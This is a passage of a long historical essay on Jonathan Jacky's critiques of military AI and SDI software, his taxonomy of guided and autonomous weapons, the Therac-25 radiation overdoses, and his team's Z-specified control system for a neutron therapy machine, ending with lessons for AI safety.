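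Jacky's political complaint looked stronger over time. In the summer of 1986 DARPA added "smart weapons" to the programme, including an unmanned aircraft that would find and bomb targets far behind enemy lines. CPSR had predicted that the land vehicle would lead to something like this. The SDI organisation also began funding some of the programme's computer research, with $15.2 million in fiscal 1987, so the two programmes were less separate than in 1983.

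Later writers have mostly been unenthusiastic about DARPA's programme. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the Roland and Shiman history, describes the results as mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, asks whether small steps forward are worth billions of dollars. This programme cost about $1 billion over a decade, and some of its research led to better results later. Carnegie Mellon kept improving its self-driving vehicles, and one later reached 62 miles per hour on a highway. It used neural networks, which learn from examples, a method that DARPA's planners had discounted.

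### Three kinds of weapon

Neumann (1987), in *RISKS DIGEST 4.64*, published Jacky's comments on a cover story about high-technology weapons in *US News and World Report*. Jacky complained that the magazine had blurred the differences between three kinds:

- **Precision-guided weapons.** A soldier selects the target and guides the weapon all the way, for instance by keeping a laser on it. Jacky thought these often worked well, though the soldier often had to stay exposed until the weapon hit.
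- **"Fire and forget" weapons.** A soldier selects the target and the weapon guides itself there. Jacky considered this significantly harder. The best examples needed a very conspicuous target, like the HARM missile, which homes in on radar transmitters.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The weapon selects the target. "I have a lot of trouble with this one," Jacky wrote.

Jacky mainly questioned whether the weapons could recognize their targets. The magazine described a bomb that would fly along a planned route until it detected something that matched a stick-figure picture of a target, such as a railway bridge. From what he knew of image understanding, Jacky would not have thought this feasible, and he wondered whether the reporter had misunderstood something speculative like DARPA's 1983 plan. Another weapon, SADARM, was further along. An artillery shell would release small munitions on parachutes,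 which would spin as they fell and scan the ground for the "telltale signatures" of self-propelled guns. Jacky asked what these signatures were, and whether such a weapon could tell a tank from a truck or a jeep.

The bridge bomb shows that his categories are not always easy to apply. If the picture is of one particular bridge, a person has selected the target and the bomb is only "fire and forget", but if it is of railway bridges in general, the bomb selects the target itself.

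Jacky also objected to the magazine achieving balance by quoting a supporter who said the weapons would be effective and a critic who said they might not be. He thought it ought to be possible to design tests that would settle the matter, since "maybe A is right and B is wrong". That meant accepting the result if the weapons passed. But he praised the article's explanation that NATO wanted such weapons because West Germany would soon have far fewer young men to draft and no American president was likely to bring back the draft.

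### Which doubts have survived?

Several of Jacky's doubts about particular weapons have not held up. He had heard that AMRAAM, a "fire and forget" air-to-air missile, was in trouble, but it entered service in 1991 and became a standard Western weapon. American artillery fired SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003, and Ukraine has used similar European shells against Russian armour. Missiles that compare a camera's view with a stored picture of the target now hit bridges, though people still choose the targets.

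The general doubt about image recognition is out of date as well. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate on a standard test, with 1,000 categories of photograph, from about 26 per cent to about 15. Within three years the best networks were below 5 per cent. Small drones can now carry this kind of software. In Ukraine, a pilot can mark a vehicle on a screen, and the drone then steers itself for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Journalists often call such drones autonomous even though a person has selected the target, the same confusion Jacky found in 1987.

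Some weapons do select their own targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects. This takes little discrimination because a working radar emits signals that reveal its position, but finding a hidden tank is harder.

The problem of the radar and the four aircraft also persists. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA exercise in which engineers spent days training a system to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like. Its engineers could add somersaults to the training data, but the next opponents would try something else.

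The Pentagon's written policy on testing is now in line with Jacky's views. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for realistic trials against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and for new testing after changes to the system. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half. Armed forces also publish few detailed test results, so the public still mostly hears from supporters and critics.

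Good tests could show how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing, but not what error rate is acceptable or whether a machine should choose targets at all. Governments have been discussing that in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The experts will have to define autonomous weapons. Jacky's definition would exclude a drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot chose.

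## What did radiation machines show about software that can kill?

SDI never had to stop a missile, so its critics could only predict that its software would fail. Actual failures occurred in hospitals, where a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had installed eleven of these machines. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

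Jacky's *Atlantic* article could not have used these accidents as evidence. The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985, when the June issue would normally have been on sale already. Nobody traced an overdose to the software until April 1986. In June 1986, Jacky posted to the RISKS digest about a radiation overdose.

### The accident in Tyler

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, it would reach the patient at full strength.

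On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for his ninth radiation treatment after back surgery. Most treatments used X-rays, so she typed "x" out of habit. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons. She then pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, which showed "beam ready".

The computer was running several tasks at once, and they shared data without properly coordinating their access to it. As Leveson and Turner explain, the correction went wrong like this:

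1. One task read the "x", looked up the beam settings for X-rays and started adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. During the wait, a timing routine was supposed to watch for corrections. It did so only while a certain flag was on, and it turned the flag off itself at the end of its first pass. It missed any later correction.
3. A different task read the new "e" and moved the turntable to the electron position.
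4. The first task finished and moved on without reading the entry again.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the program apparently did not check that the two agreed. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition because the result depends on which task reaches the shared data first.

When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly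 90 to 140 times the 180 he should have received. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died within three weeks.

The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. The error appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. The operator had become quick through practice, so the earlier treatments had mostly tested the software with slower typing.

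### Denials and fuses

According to Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, AECL's staff said after the first accident there that the machine could not overdose a patient and that they knew of no other cases. A month earlier, the company had written much the same to a hospital in Yakima, Washington. It already knew about an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, which it had blamed on a faulty switch. After changing the switch, AECL announced that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". The Yakima physicist later cited this figure to explain why the staff had not suspected the machine.

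Hager took the machine out of service after the second accident and worked with the operator until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that it required fast typing.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. Nobody could have obtained such a number by testing. *Accidents waiting to happen* (1995), a Times Higher Education review of two books on computer risks, noted that safety standards can require less than one failure in a billion hours, while testing software seemed to achieve only about one in 10,000.

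An older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, and some of these triggered the error. But the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so it only blew a fuse. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25. The comparison suggests that removing hardware protection mattered more than the programming error did.

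The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. As a stopgap, AECL told hospitals to remove the up-arrow key. In January 1987, while the company and the regulator were still negotiating a permanent repair, the Yakima machine overdosed another patient because of a different error. Microsoft's *Bad Medicine* explains that a one-byte variable returned to zero on every 256th pass, and if the operator pressed the "set" button at that instant, the beam could come on unexpectedly. AECL eventually added hardware safeguards against software errors.

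### What Jacky recommended

Jacky wrote about such failures in "Programmed for Disaster" (*The Sciences*, 1989) and in "Safety-Critical Computing", a review article in a 1991 collection. The computer scientist Kling (1993), in *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science*, compared Jacky's 1991 account of the Therac-25 with an early version of Leveson and Turner's. Jacky, Leveson and Turner all found that AECL had treated each repair as the final one, and they thought even the best company was unlikely to produce an error-free system without good reports from its users.

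Among the other causes, Jacky emphasised the pressure on low-skilled operators to work fast, and screens that did not make important error messages stand out. Leveson and Turner gave less weight to working conditions and more to the failure to warn regulators and other hospitals. The Tyler case supports Jacky on the error messages, but the operator there was experienced, and her skill exposed the fault.

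Jacky's main recommendation was to license the people who develop such systems, to ensure a minimum of competence. Leveson and Turner preferred more training and better communication between manufacturers and customers. Licensing would at least have forced AECL to ask who was writing its software. One person wrote the Therac-25 program, and none of the AECL employees who testified in one lawsuit could describe that programmer's education or experience. But a licensed programmer might still have worked for a company that left out the interlocks, and licensing would not have ensured that the hospital in Yakima heard about the accident in Hamilton. The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, then dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it.

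### The neutron therapy machine

Jacky also had to build a system of this kind. The University of Washington's machine treats cancer with neutrons and shapes the beam with movable metal leaves. It began treating patients in 1984 with the manufacturer's control program. Jacky, Unger and colleagues (1996) recall in *Experience with Z Developing a Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* that the manufacturer spent several months correcting that program at the hospital before anyone could use it on patients. Jacky co-wrote a 1984 conference paper on the installation, so he probably knew about these repairs when he wrote for *The Atlantic*.

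The hospital switched to the team's new control system in July 1999. *A Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* (Jacky, Risler and colleagues, 2001) describes a system that used software only where the team could justify the effort and risk. The buttons that turned the beam on and off were hard-wired. If a computer crashed, other mechanisms turned the beam off. Nobody could edit a prescription at the console, so the mistake in Tyler could not have happened there in the same way. The machine's physical design also limited the dose to medically reasonable values, although a software error could still have contributed to a dose three times too large or too small.

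### A safety condition in Z

The team wrote much of the design in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. Jacky learned it for this project and later wrote a textbook, *The Way of Z* (1997). The central safety condition is short:

```
SafeTreatment
    measured, prescribed : SETUP
    ----------------------------
    safe(measured)
    match(measured, prescribed)
    prescribed ∈ ran prescription
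```

A setup gives a value to each of the machine's settings, such as the position of a leaf. The line above the horizontal rule introduces two setups, the one the sensors measure and the one the doctors prescribed. The lines below it require that the measured setup be physically safe, that it match the prescribed one, and that the prescribed one be in the hospital's database ("ran", for range, means the set of all setups stored there). The program checks these conditions repeatedly. If any is false, it sets an interlock that keeps the beam off.

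A simplified example shows how such a condition helps a programmer. Take the rule "if the beam is on, the settings match the prescription". The programmer assumes that the rule holds before each operation and asks whether it must still hold afterwards:

- **Turning the beam on.** The beam is on afterwards, so the rule holds only if the settings match. The program must therefore refuse to turn on the beam when they don't.
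- **Choosing another prescription.** The settings may no longer match. This breaks the rule if the beam is on, but not if it is off, so the program must refuse while the beam is on. The Seattle program did refuse.

In *Specifying a safety-critical control system in Z*, Jacky (1995) proposed a method for calculating interlock conditions from safety rules. Like any proof, the method covers every possible combination of settings at once. Anyone who had applied it to the Therac-25's edit command would have had to ask what happened to the magnets when the mode changed.

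It might not have exposed the race, because the reasoning treats each operation as a single step, and in Tyler two tasks overlapped. For timing problems, Jacky's team used model checking, in which a computer works through every possible order of events, but they could do this only for a much simplified version of the program.

### Was it worth the effort?

By 1996 the team had spent about six person-years on the control program, including learning Z and writing versions they threw away. The finished program had 15,786 lines, plus 2,103 lines of Z. Jacky and Unger's other project produced a 40,000-line treatment-planning program in about seven person-years. The team attributed the difference in output to the difficulty of controlling dangerous equipment, not to Z, but they had no control program written without Z for comparison.

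The team used the most rigorous method, a formal derivation from the specification, for only about a page of code. The code failed almost as soon as they tested it. The derivation was sound, but the specification was incomplete because the team had based it on too narrow an example. They corrected the specification, repeated the derivation, and had found no more errors in that code by the time they wrote their 1996 report.

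By May 2001 the system had delivered more than 9,000 fields (a field is one configuration of the beam). According to Jacky and colleagues, it had never delivered an incorrect treatment. Its users had found ten errors, or about 0.6 per thousand lines of code, compared with 2.1 in the team's earlier planning software. The worst errors put wrong doses or treatment counts in the records, and therapists noticed them the same day. The program had also crashed twelve times just after the beam switched off, and nobody had found out why.

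This is a good result, but not all of it is due to Z. The team also reviewed the code carefully and automated many tests. The old control program, which they had not specified in Z, had an excellent safety record too. *Routine operation of the University of Washington fast neutron therapy facility* reports that the machine treated over 1,800 patients in its first 14 years, and that in the last ten of those years equipment problems prevented less than 1.5 per cent of scheduled sessions. Z's most plausible benefits were a clearer design and fewer errors to fix at the hospital.

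### From the hospital to the battlefield

A therapy machine can safely stop, which is a great advantage over a missile defence. All twelve of those crashes were harmless because the beam was off and the staff could restart the program. A missile defence that shut down during an attack would let the missiles through. Independent interlocks could keep it from firing without permission, but they could not make it hit the incoming missiles.

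The therapy machine's task is also much better defined than missile defence. Its sensors can measure the position of a collimator leaf, and no adversary is trying to deceive them, as the Soviets would have tried to deceive SDI's. The hospital ran its program thousands of times and corrected the errors that turned up, which SDI's programmers could not have done.

The Therac-25 had most of these advantages and still killed people, which supports Jacky's general warning against trusting software because it has worked so far. The accidents don't show that SDI would have failed. AECL's engineering was poor, and a military contractor might have done better, although Leveson and Turner thought AECL's mistakes were fairly common. The standard of success also differs, because the Eastport panel would have accepted an imperfect defence, while a hospital can't accept a machine that kills one patient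 in a thousand.

### Software that learns from examples

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from work on safety in conventional automation. The lesson about independent safeguards applies easily to AI, since an interlock can turn off a beam whether a person or a neural network wrote the instructions. However, the interlock can check only for conditions that someone has been able to define.

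This limit is serious even without AI. In Panama in 2000 and 2001, hospital staff entered the shapes of radiation shields in a way that their planning software accepted but processed incorrectly. The software calculated much longer treatment times than it should have, and 28 patients received overdoses. Jacky's SafeTreatment condition would not have helped, because the machine was delivering the planned treatment. Many hospitals now use neural networks to outline tumours and organs before treatment. If a network draws the outline in the wrong place and the doctor approves it, the machine can again match its prescription and irradiate the wrong tissue.

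AI systems can now do much of the work of proving that software meets its specification, and a proof checker can catch their mistakes. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, after roughly 20 person-years of work. Jacky's team did most of its checking by eye and would have benefited from AI's help. But the team also found that agreeing on the requirements with the machine's users was a major part of the project, and faster proving does not determine what the requirements should be.

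For an autonomous weapon, engineers could write a rule that forbids attacks outside a certain area or after a certain time, because position and time are easy to measure. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule for what counts as a tank, so engineers train a network on pictures of tanks and have no formula to check its answers against.
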